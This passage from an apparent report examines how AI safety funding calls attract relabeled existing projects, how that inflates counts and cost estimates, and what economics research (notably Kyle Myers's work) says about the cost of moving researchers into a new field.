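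Resubmitting a proposal becomes relabeling when the new call is on a different topic and only the proposal's wording changes. For example, a study of how hospitals buy AI software fits a call on protecting institutions. Sending it to the Alignment Project with "alignment" added to the title and the same interviews planned would be relabeling. UK AISI warned applicants who might reapply in future rounds that it would reject exact copies during its initial checks. That rule saves reviewers' time, but it can't stop relabeling, because a relabeled proposal isn't an exact copy.

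### How renamed projects inflate the figures

Suppose a funder wants more research on detecting dangerous behavior in AI systems. It counts 10 projects in this area, then issues a call and makes 20 awards. When it counts again, it finds 30 projects, so the area appears to have tripled.

But 8 of the 20 winners, like the lab with the scans, were already doing the same work under another name, so only 12 projects are new. The funder missed the other 8 the first time because it searched for words they weren't using. The correct totals depend on whether the 8 renamed projects help with the problem the funder cares about.

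| | Projects before | Projects after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder's count | 10 | 30 | 200% |
| If the renamed projects help with the problem | 18 | 30 | 67% |
| If they don't | 10 | 22 | 120% |

A funder that counts renamed projects as new overestimates the field's growth, whether or not those projects help. If they don't help, it also overestimates how much research is being done on the subject, which is probably the worse mistake. For example, a funder that counts 30 projects and considers that enough may choose a different subject for its next call, when only 22 groups are working on this one.

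The cost is misleading too. The funder spent £9 million, and £450,000 per project looks reasonable, but it paid £750,000 for each of the 12 new ones. If *r* is the share of the money that goes to renamed projects, and the awards are of similar size, then

cost per new project = average award ÷ (1 − *r*)

With a tenth of the awards renamed, a new project costs 11% more than it seems to. With half of them renamed, it costs twice as much. (This treats the money for renamed projects as wasted, which is too harsh if it let those labs do more work or freed their other funds for something new.)

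The US government similarly overcounted its research on the risks of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. For 2006, federal agencies reported spending $37.7 million on research into its dangers for health, safety and the environment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 22 of the 119 projects that five agencies had counted weren't focused on those dangers. Many were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. The 22 projects made up about 20% of the reported money, or some $7.5 million.

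GAO blamed the way agencies had to report their projects and did not accuse researchers of disguising their work. Funders can evidently inflate a count of projects even when applicants describe their work accurately. An AI safety funder could make the same mistake by classifying a project that uses AI to find software bugs as research on the dangers of AI.

By 2010, the reported total had grown to about $90 million. GAO later found that 18% of the 2010 projects it examined did not clearly have risks as their main focus. The two reviews used somewhat different tests, but if the misfiled share stayed roughly constant, the growth was real even though the totals were too high. A trend is less reliable when that share changes, as it might in the first year of a new call, when researchers could relabel many existing projects at once.

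### What reviewers can check

UK AISI's additionality test for its Challenge Fund is the most direct attempt to exclude work that would happen anyway. The Alignment Project had no such test among its five criteria, but applicants had to declare any other funding and explain in a short budget statement why their organization needed the money.

Reviewers can sometimes disprove an applicant's claim that a project wouldn't happen without the grant, for example by finding its results already online or the same project listed on another funder's website. But they can't confirm the claim, because an applicant who plans to do the work anyway on an ordinary university salary leaves no record of that plan for them to find.

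Additionality also differs from relabeling, so the test could admit some relabeled projects and reject some real changes of direction. If the lab with the scans were about to run out of money and no medical funder would renew its grant, it could truthfully write that its work would stop without the Challenge Fund, even though only the title was new. A professor who had already decided to spend a year on control evaluations would fail the test, even if the subject were entirely new to them.

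Other parts of an application can favor familiar work. In *Governing Science* (2016), a review of research on how policy affects what scientists study, Gläser and Laudel concluded that competitive grants seem to discourage changes of topic, because reviewers prefer proposals linked to an applicant's earlier expertise. The Alignment Project judged teams on their track record and expected them to have the necessary skills already. Applicants who must also argue that their project wouldn't otherwise happen have to show both experience and novelty, and experience is very easy to show with a lightly renamed project.

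Gläser and Laudel also cite several studies in which researchers "bootleg" money, using grants they hold for something else to start new work. This is the reverse of relabeling, since the new research is done under an old title. If AI safety researchers do it too, some of the field's new projects are funded by grants for other subjects, and a funder would not count them.

Open Philanthropy set a high bar for certain topics in its 2025 call, which probably kept out some weak proposals, but a strong existing project could still clear it. The definitions in its guide may do more to keep out existing projects. Some researchers use "unlearning" for any method of making a model forget information, but applicants under that heading had to test whether the information stayed lost when an attacker had full access to the model's internal numbers. Applicants studying jailbreaks (inputs that get a model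 to break its developers' rules) had to look for cases where the model competently pursues a harmful goal. Cases where it makes a mistake or misunderstands did not count, because Open Philanthropy expected such failures to fade as models improved.

A reviewer can check requirements like these from the research plan, without guessing at applicants' motives or alternatives. For example, a privacy group whose software deletes customers' records from a model might currently test it only by asking the model about the customers. To qualify, the group would have to add a much harder test, which would be new work even if the software wasn't new. Open Philanthropy explained its definitions in terms of the dangers it wanted to study, so any effect on relabeling may be a side benefit. But strict definitions also exclude outsiders whose good ideas don't match them.

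Software could also help by comparing a proposal with the applicant's earlier papers. The economist Kyle Myers made a similar comparison between scientists' past work and the topics of biomedical funding calls. But a high similarity score could come from either a renamed project or an old method applied to a new question, and a low score might mean only that the applicant had rewritten the proposal thoroughly.

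### Safety labels on capability research

A project can be new and still not count as safety research. *Safetywashing* proposes defining AI safety research as work on clearly stated goals that can be measured separately from general progress in capabilities. The definition is meant to make it harder to present capability gains as safety progress.

The basic check is to score many models on general ability and on a safety benchmark, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.9, general ability would statistically account for 81% (0.9²) of the variation in safety scores, and a developer could expect to do better on the benchmark just by building a more capable model. With a correlation of 0.2, general ability would account for only 4% of the variation, so the benchmark would mostly measure something else.

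A funder could run this check on the benchmarks that applicants plan to use, and it would be most useful for judging proposals that promise to raise a score. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, since it could be measuring some irrelevant skill. A benchmark can still be worth using despite a high correlation, because some dangers may shrink as models become more capable. But funders have less reason to give safety grants for research on those dangers if companies will fix them anyway while improving their products.

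*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) provides a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own work. (An "x-risk", or existential risk, is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future.) Researchers explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and describe a way it might hasten those capabilities or x-risks. They also say whether it helps with any of a long list of ordinary research goals, including efficiency, reasoning and planning.

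A funder could add these questions to its application form. Applicants would answer them as self-interestedly as they write the rest of a proposal, but having to name a downside would give reviewers a specific claim to dispute. Neither the questions nor the correlation check would show that the lab with the scans had relabeled its project. Its detector may well be useful for safety and have little to do with general ability. The proposal is relabeled because the work already existed, and both checks examine the work's effects rather than when it began.

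### Renaming in other sciences

Nanotechnology is the most familiar example of research being renamed. The word first suggested tiny machines built atom by atom. In *"NANO" A GIGANTIC LABEL* (2003), Mark Ratner, who wrote an introductory book on nanotechnology, complained that scientists were doing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science and "dressing (their research) up" with the name.

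Soft Machines' *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology* recounts how another scientist was asked at a seminar what would happen if the funding dried up and the word "nano" made grant applications fail. The first reaction was that nothing would change, and it was tempting to assume researchers would "just relabel their work yet again".

These are only insiders' impressions. Gläser and Laudel describe research that is consistent with them, including a study in which people working in nanotechnology, materials science and synthetic biology remained strongly rooted in their original disciplines. They also discuss "umbrella terms", names with no clear boundaries that help scientists win support for work they can't yet describe precisely. Such a term can suggest a joint effort where none exists. "AI safety" has some of the same uses, since it covers both hospital procurement and the mathematics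 of superintelligence.

Scientists can describe the same work in different ways. Science|Business' *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?* (2006), a press summary of a study by Jane Calvert of the University of Exeter, reports that academics call their work relevant to industry when that helps a grant proposal, then call it "pure research" when someone asks how a business might use it. They aren't necessarily lying, because a single project can fit both descriptions.

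But funding often changes the research as well as its description. Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, who increasingly depended on outside money. They had strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research to them, and the adaptation affected the research, including its quality and how innovative it was. The strategies differed between the two countries and between top scientists and the rest. Interviewees may misreport their own behavior, though they have little reason to invent compromises that make them look worse.

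A later chapter, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023), describes four kinds of response: adapting the content of research, changing the resources available, finding ways to obtain money, and finding ways to use it. All four affect the content and conduct of research in some way, so a researcher who sees a new title as just a way to get money may still end up doing different work.

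Gläser and Laudel reached a similar view of targeted funding in general. They had little doubt that it both increases research on the intended topics and encourages what they call window dressing. The extent of each effect is less clear, and they thought it depended on many other factors.

Whether researchers rename existing projects to fit a call may depend partly on how much unrestricted funding they have. Gläser and Laudel describe a 1996 comparison by Leydesdorff and Gauthier of how Dutch and Canadian scientists responded to national priority programmes. The Canadians seemed to treat the programmes as another source of money for their existing research, while the Dutch used them to expand the chosen specialties. Leydesdorff and Gauthier thought this was partly because the Dutch had more unrestricted funding to pay for their existing work, while the Canadians needed the programme money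 to continue theirs.

If AI safety calls work the same way, the researchers most likely to rename a project are those whose labs would otherwise run short of money, whatever they think of AI safety. A funder might then get more new work from well-funded professors, who need the grant least. It could also make other researchers less tempted to rename projects by offering awards large enough to pay for new people. UK AISI offered up to £1 million per project and said it would consider larger requests. Awards of that size could do this in principle, while the small grants of 2015 often could not.

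*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) studied calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, each for a type of research the foundation had chosen. It compared winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who hadn't applied by how close their research topics were to the call's. Applicants moved toward the call's topics more than non-applicants did, but rejected applicants moved at a similar rate to winners. Differences in how much people published did not explain the results.

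This result counts against the idea that most applications only relabel existing projects, because a rejected applicant who had only changed a title would have little reason to keep moving toward the call's topics afterwards. Winning the money also seems to have made little difference to the shift, which is uncomfortable for funders. Writing a proposal may have got people interested, or those who applied may already have been heading that way. Mancuso and Broström say they haven't fully separated these explanations. Some of the movement could also be in vocabulary, if researchers used the call's terms in their papers while asking much the same questions as before.

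The Swedish result suggests that some of the people behind the Alignment Project's 740 or more failed applications may be doing work close to what they proposed, without its funding. If so, counting only the winners would miss some of the call's influence, and would credit its money with work that the winners might have done anyway.

### The case for letting people rename their work

A renamed project may be what a funder needs. When researchers in natural language processing adopted the term "mechanistic interpretability", the term described fairly well what many of them already did. A medical imaging lab may have a detector that an AI safety team would want to use, but nobody on that team reads medical imaging journals. In such cases a new title helps people find the work, and the grant may pay for the conversations needed to adapt it.

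Calls also give researchers a reason to adjust existing plans. fpol.no's *How project funding contributes to science society communication* presents thematic calls as a way for society to communicate with scientists, so that those already interested in a problem can tailor their research toward it. Tailoring changes more than a project's title but stops short of starting a new project, and it is probably the most a funder can expect from a professor whose PhD students are halfway through their theses.

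Researchers may also change their plans after winning a grant. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers and found that changes of direction between grant and publication were common. Some followed a failure or a lucky discovery, and others came from collaborators or the institution, as when malaria researchers had to switch to COVID. A relabeled project could therefore turn into real safety research. The Alignment Project might make this more likely, because its grantees typically have monthly calls with their research sponsor, who is an AI safety expert. But projects can also drift from a promising safety question back to whatever the lab does best.

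There is less support for the hope that researchers who rename their work to fit a call will stay in the field for good. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen studied 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They used statistical matching to compare researchers funded to work on funders' themes with those funded to pursue their own ideas. Researchers with thematic grants shifted their interests slightly more, but both groups tended to drift back toward their original interests when the money ran out.

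A study of Norwegian and Swiss grants by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) was also discouraging. It concluded that targeted calls don't change what scientists study in the longer term, according to Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape*. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* compares everything the lead researchers published before, during and after their grants, not just the papers from the funded projects. It would therefore show researchers returning to their old subjects even if the funded project went well. But it covers only publications, so it could miss other effects, such as a student who trained on the project and later joined an AI safety group.

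Averages like these may not apply to AI safety, where interest and jobs have been growing quickly and a researcher who wants to stay has more places to work. Still, they make it risky to fund a relabeled project mainly in the hope that its author will switch to AI safety. The project should be worth funding for its own results, and worth more than the best proposal it displaces. The Alignment Project funded only about one in 13 applications, so the displaced proposal might have been quite good.

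Much of the harm from renaming comes from not knowing which projects are old. Thinking Machines invites people whose safety projects are already under way, so its applicants have little reason to disguise them. Other funders could ask whether a proposal continues existing work and promise not to penalize those that do. Some applicants wouldn't believe the promise, but a funder that kept it could count continuing projects separately from new ones.

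## What it takes to move a researcher to a new subject

Renaming a project takes a researcher almost no effort, so whether anyone makes a real change instead depends largely on how difficult that change would be. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers estimated how much grant money it would take to get biomedical scientists to work on something slightly further from their usual subject, and concluded that it would take a lot.

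### How Myers estimated the cost

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose almost any medical research in its open competitions. It also issues targeted calls, each with about $2–3 million set aside for a fairly narrow topic, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in the research they fund, though Congress also asks for particular subjects. Thomas Insel, when he was director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said one purpose was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected", and AI safety funders hope to do much the same.

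Myers first needed to know how far each scientist would have to move to answer each call. He compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles:

similarity of two documents = sum over all topics of (weight of the topic in one × weight of the topic in the other)

A topic gets a high weight in a document if it comes up often there and rarely elsewhere. Two papers that keep mentioning the dengue virus would therefore score much higher than two that keep mentioning patients.

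He then modelled each scientist's decision about whether to apply. In simplified form,

chance of applying = effect of similarity + effect of the money in the call + effect of expected rivals + effects of other features of the call and the scientist

We can estimate the cost of moving a scientist to a new subject by comparing how money and a call's similarity to their own work affect their chance of applying. If, to use invented numbers, one extra point of similarity raises that chance as much as an extra $200,000 does, a scientist would need $200,000 more to be equally likely to apply to a call one point less similar to their work.

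Myers couldn't observe how many rivals each scientist expected, so he predicted the number from how well other scientists' earlier work matched the call. The number who actually applied would have been a poor substitute, because an attractive topic draws many scientists at once, which can make it look as if competition doesn't deter them.

In his online appendix, Myers reports results for 20,221,541 pairings of a scientist with a funding call, with roughly 140,000 potential applicants. The data cover 2002–2009, according to ACSH, an American group that writes about science for the public, which summarized an earlier version of the paper.

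### Most applicants stay close to their own work

On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to any given call, but the chance was much higher when the call matched their earlier papers. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on applying of being at the 80th percentile. A scientist at the 80th percentile is already closer to the call than four in five of the others, so nearly all the response came from people working on almost the same subject as the call.

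Money mattered much less than similarity. In several versions of Myers's model that measured both in standard deviations, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity had about 3 to 9 times the effect of the same increase in money. In each of these versions that included expected rivals, a one-standard-deviation increase in expected rivals deterred scientists slightly more than the same increase in money attracted them. A funder that advertises a large budget may therefore lose much of the benefit if it also attracts more competitors.

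The targeted calls also drew relatively few new investigators, a status NIH defines by past grants. In the subset of the data Myers used to study productivity, new investigators submitted 19.5% of the 4,949 applications to targeted calls, compared with 25.9% of the 29,488 applications to open competitions. There might be several causes, and a scientist can be new to NIH without being new to the topic, but the gap suggests that listing neglected topics isn't enough to bring in new people.

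Things other than money can also draw scientists into a subject. Myers cites work by Azoulay and colleagues, who found that scientists from neighboring fields moved into a field after researchers in it died prematurely. The newcomers may have faced less competition or fewer gatekeepers. If that also holds in AI safety, a funder could attract some outsiders just by changing who reviews their proposals.

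### The price of a 30% change

In a 2019 summary for a London School of Economics blog, Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million in funding to change their research by 30%. He described changes of that size as common, but noted that $4 million was much more than any of the NIH's usual grants provided.

Myers estimated that expected NIH funding would have to increase fourfold to make an average next project as attractive to a scientist as one close to their last. The difference between the two is small. In an example from Myers's appendix, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in the same species, and an average one would be testing a DNA vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys.

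The figures differ between versions of the study. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* reproduces the abstract of the 2018 working paper, whose claims about the benefits of targeted calls were more cautious than those in the published article.

| Version | Cost of a small change in direction | Whether targeted calls are worth it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 working paper | Four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, for a change of one standard deviation | Costs and benefits much like those of undirected research |
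| 2019 summary | Roughly $4 million for a 30% change | Winners' research changes, but only for a few years |
| 2020 article and appendix | Four times the expected funding for a change of one standard deviation | More productive applicants may more than make up for the extra cost |

The estimates are probably closer than they look. According to ACSH, the typical grant from a targeted call lasts four years, so an extra $1 million a year adds up to $4 million.

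Giving any one scientist $4 million would not necessarily produce a 30% change. Myers inferred the price from how applications rose with the total money in a call, which several winners usually share. The $4 million is also above the usual budget of these calls, so the estimate relies on the pattern holding beyond the range of most of the data. And if scientists disliked the neglected topics for reasons other than how far those topics were from their own work, the estimated cost of moving could wrongly include the effect of that dislike.

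The finding that scientists respond far more to a call's similarity to their own work than to the money it offers is more reliable than the dollar figure. It held whether Myers measured similarity to a scientist's closest paper or took the average or median across their papers.

### How long the change lasted

Myers also asked whether winning a grant changed what scientists did next. Winners usually had better proposals than losers, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. He instead made use of how NIH awards grants. Panels organized by scientific subject score the proposals, but each disease institute pays for grants from its own budget, so two proposals with the same score can have different chances if one institute has more money that year.

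Winners published more than equally rated applicants who lost, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. But Myers found that both effects faded after four to five years, about when a four-year grant would have run out. He suggested that a lasting change might take much larger sums.

The Swedish study by Mancuso and Broström found, by contrast, that rejected applicants moved toward a call's topics about as much as winners did. The two studies cover different countries, funders and fields, so both could be right. Myers's comparison uses budget differences unrelated to the proposals, so it is probably the better guide to the effect of the money itself. But his measure relies on the words in papers, so it too could count new vocabulary as new research.

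The 2020 article is more positive about targeted calls than these results might suggest, because Myers concluded that more productive scientists were pursuing them. The difference in productivity appeared only after scientists applied. Both groups of applicants had previously published about 17 papers as first or last author. Afterwards, applicants to targeted calls published about 10.3 such papers on average, and applicants to open competitions about 9.0. Myers found no clear difference in how the two kinds of grant affected the standing of the journals where winners published.

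An AI safety funder could benefit from a call even if most of the winners later left the field, since four years of work by a very good economist may be worth the money. But if the funder mainly wants to enlarge the field, those departures are a problem, because it would have to keep paying people or find another way to make them stay.

### What professors would do with a larger or longer grant

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors what they would do with a grant they had already won. They emailed 131,672 academics at about 150 large American research institutions between October 2022 and March 2023. Only 3.3% completed the survey, which left 4,175 professors who did research. Respondents and non-respondents looked similar in their funding and publications.

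Myers and Tham asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant with a randomly chosen size, between $100,000 and $2 million, and length, from 2 to 10 years. The professor could spend the money on any research project, and picked the two most important changes the grant would make possible from a list of five.

| Change | Share of professors who chose it |
|---|---|
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% |
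| Pursue riskier projects | 53% |
| Work faster | 36% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% |

Myers and Tham estimate from their survey of professors that raising a grant from $100,000 to $2 million increases the share who would expand ongoing projects by about 8 percentage points and lowers the share who would try new directions by about 5. The drop in new directions was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of effects they had tested. At most, the survey shows that larger grants don't push people toward new subjects.

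One of their explanations is that new projects depend on people who are hard to find, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills. A professor can explore an idea cheaply, but expanding it soon gets expensive. They also found that professors would spend a smaller share of a larger grant on other people's salaries. If the explanation is right, a funder might do better to offer a modest grant for a trial project and a larger one if it goes well. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 joint call partly follows this approach by including a pilot-study tier.

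Longer grants had no clear effect on new directions either, although they made tenured professors more willing to take risks. Professors would give up only about $57,000, or 7% of the average grant in the survey, for an extra year to spend the money. A funder therefore couldn't make up for a small award by offering more time.

Earlier evidence was more encouraging. Myers and Tham describe a study by Azoulay and colleagues, who compared leading biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with others funded by the NIH. The institute's grants were larger, lasted longer and had fewer restrictions, and its scientists were more likely to change research direction. But it is hard to tell which feature of the grants was responsible. Freedom to follow an interest may matter more than the amount of money, and a targeted call offers less of that freedom.

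The survey is limited evidence here because the money was imaginary and professors could spend it on their existing work, which an AI safety call would not allow unless that work already fit. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who applies more than what the winners do. So a funder that wants newcomers may have most of its effect by influencing who applies, before it makes any awards.

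### What an application to the Alignment Project was worth

The same comparison of money and effort can be made for AI safety. With an average award of about £450,000 and odds of at most 60 in 800, the average application to the Alignment Project was worth

£450,000 × 60 ÷ 800 = £33,750

or about £34,000. Newcomers could expect less if reviewers favored people with a record in the field. If newcomers sent in 70% of the applications and established researchers were twice as likely to win, a newcomer's application was worth about £26,000 and an established researcher's about £52,000.

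These sums are small compared with Myers's estimates. At about $1.34 to the pound, £450,000 is roughly $600,000, or 15% of the $4 million he estimated for a 30% change, and £34,000 is about $45,000, or roughly 1%. Myers's figure came from the budgets of whole calls, so neither comparison is exact. The Alignment Project's total budget was far above $4 million, but many more applicants competed for it, across many more topics.

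In one of Myers's checks on award sizes, the average NIH award was worth about $1.9 million over its life, including overheads. ACSH puts the chance of winning money in a targeted call at about one in five, so an application would be worth around $380,000 on average. That is more than eight times the value of an application to the Alignment Project, yet NIH's calls still attracted mostly scientists who were already close to the topic.

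Switching subjects looks more manageable when the effort is counted in days. Suppose an expression of interest takes 3 days, a full proposal takes 20 more, and learning enough about alignment to do the project takes 120. (All three figures are invented.) Only about one applicant in eight had to write the full proposal, so the average application would take 5.5 days. At a 7.5% success rate, that is about 73 days of applying for each award won. If only winners go on to learn about alignment, the total is about 193 days per award, or most of a working year.

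A professor might well accept that for £450,000 of research money. Besides the time spent learning, a scientist who moves also gives up unfinished papers, a reputation in the old field, and the chance of winning the next grant there. Many scientists also simply like their subject. Myers inferred his estimate from what people did, so it covers all of this.

It also matters what else the researcher could apply for. In Myers's theory, a scientist who has to choose between two competitions will enter the more demanding one only if

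expected award there − expected award elsewhere > extra cost of entering

A hypothetical economist whose usual funder offers £200,000 grants and accepts one application in four can expect an average of £50,000 from applying there. That is more than the £34,000 expected from applying to the Alignment Project, so money gives the economist no reason to choose it. A mathematician in a field with hardly any grants might find £34,000 attractive.

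Researchers can apply for funding in both AI safety and their current subject. An expression of interest takes only a few days' work, so it can be worthwhile even for someone mostly committed to another subject. This helps explain why a call with such poor odds drew over 800 applications. Some applicants probably also cared enough about the problem to accept worse terms. Others may have needed to change little, because they already worked on something close or planned to relabel a project.

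### Whether moving is cheaper in machine learning

Nobody seems to have repeated Myers's study for machine learning. The *Kyle Roy Myers* page on RePEc, an index of economics research, lists dozens of works that cite the 2020 article, and none has machine learning or AI safety in its title. The index is incomplete, but for now the comparison between machine learning and biomedicine has to rely mostly on reasoning.

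The clearest difference between fields is in equipment. Individual machines in a biomedical lab routinely cost more than $100,000, according to Myers, and a scientist who changes subject may need different ones. A machine learning group can often use the same computers for a new problem, and many models and datasets are free to download. Jason Gross first asked Jake Mendel for only $10,000 worth of computing. An economist or a theoretical computer scientist may need no equipment.

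Machine learning also changes quickly, so its researchers are used to learning new methods. Someone whose methods will be out of date in three years gives up less specialized knowledge by changing subject than someone who has spent 15 years on one family of proteins. If that loss accounts for most of the cost of moving, it could take considerably less money to move machine learning researchers than Myers's estimates suggest.

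Computing needs can make it harder for a researcher to move into AI safety. Some safety questions only arise in large models, and experiments on these models can use up a grant quickly. A professor whose group has always worked with small models would need more money, different engineering skills and perhaps access to a company's systems. Theoretical work needs much less of this, so some topics in the same call are probably much harder to move into than others.

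The speed of the field may also discourage people from moving. Someone who spends a year learning alignment could miss several conference deadlines and fall behind in their old specialty. A professor with a permanent job can risk that more easily than a PhD student who needs papers to graduate. A safety topic without an established place to publish is riskier still, as the commenter on the Amsterdam student's post argued.

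AI safety calls can also require much larger moves than those Myers put a price on. His 30% change was a vaccine researcher switching from one virus to another, with the same animals and similar methods. The lab with the medical scans would move further than that just by applying its detector to language models, and further still if it began work on control evaluations. Even if each step costs far less than in biomedicine, the total could be high because there are more steps.

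A funder can make it easier for researchers to change subjects by choosing problems that need their existing skills, as UK AISI did for economists. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris may therefore have had a smaller change to make than a computer scientist who switched from image recognition to interpretability.

A funder could also pay researchers to retrain in a new subject. Grants almost always have to produce research, though, and Myers was surprised that virtually no money from any major science funder went to retraining. The Alignment Project did not pay for training either. Other AI safety programmes, such as MATS and OpenAI's fellowship, come closer by giving people time and mentoring, but they last only months and are probably hard for a professor with a lab to join.

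Suppose a funder paid professors £50,000 each to spend six months learning about AI safety, with no research required at the end. If one in five then moved into the field (this rate and the £50,000 are invented), the funder would have spent £250,000 per new researcher, a little over half of an average Alignment Project award. It would have no results to show for the other four, which may be one reason such grants are rare.
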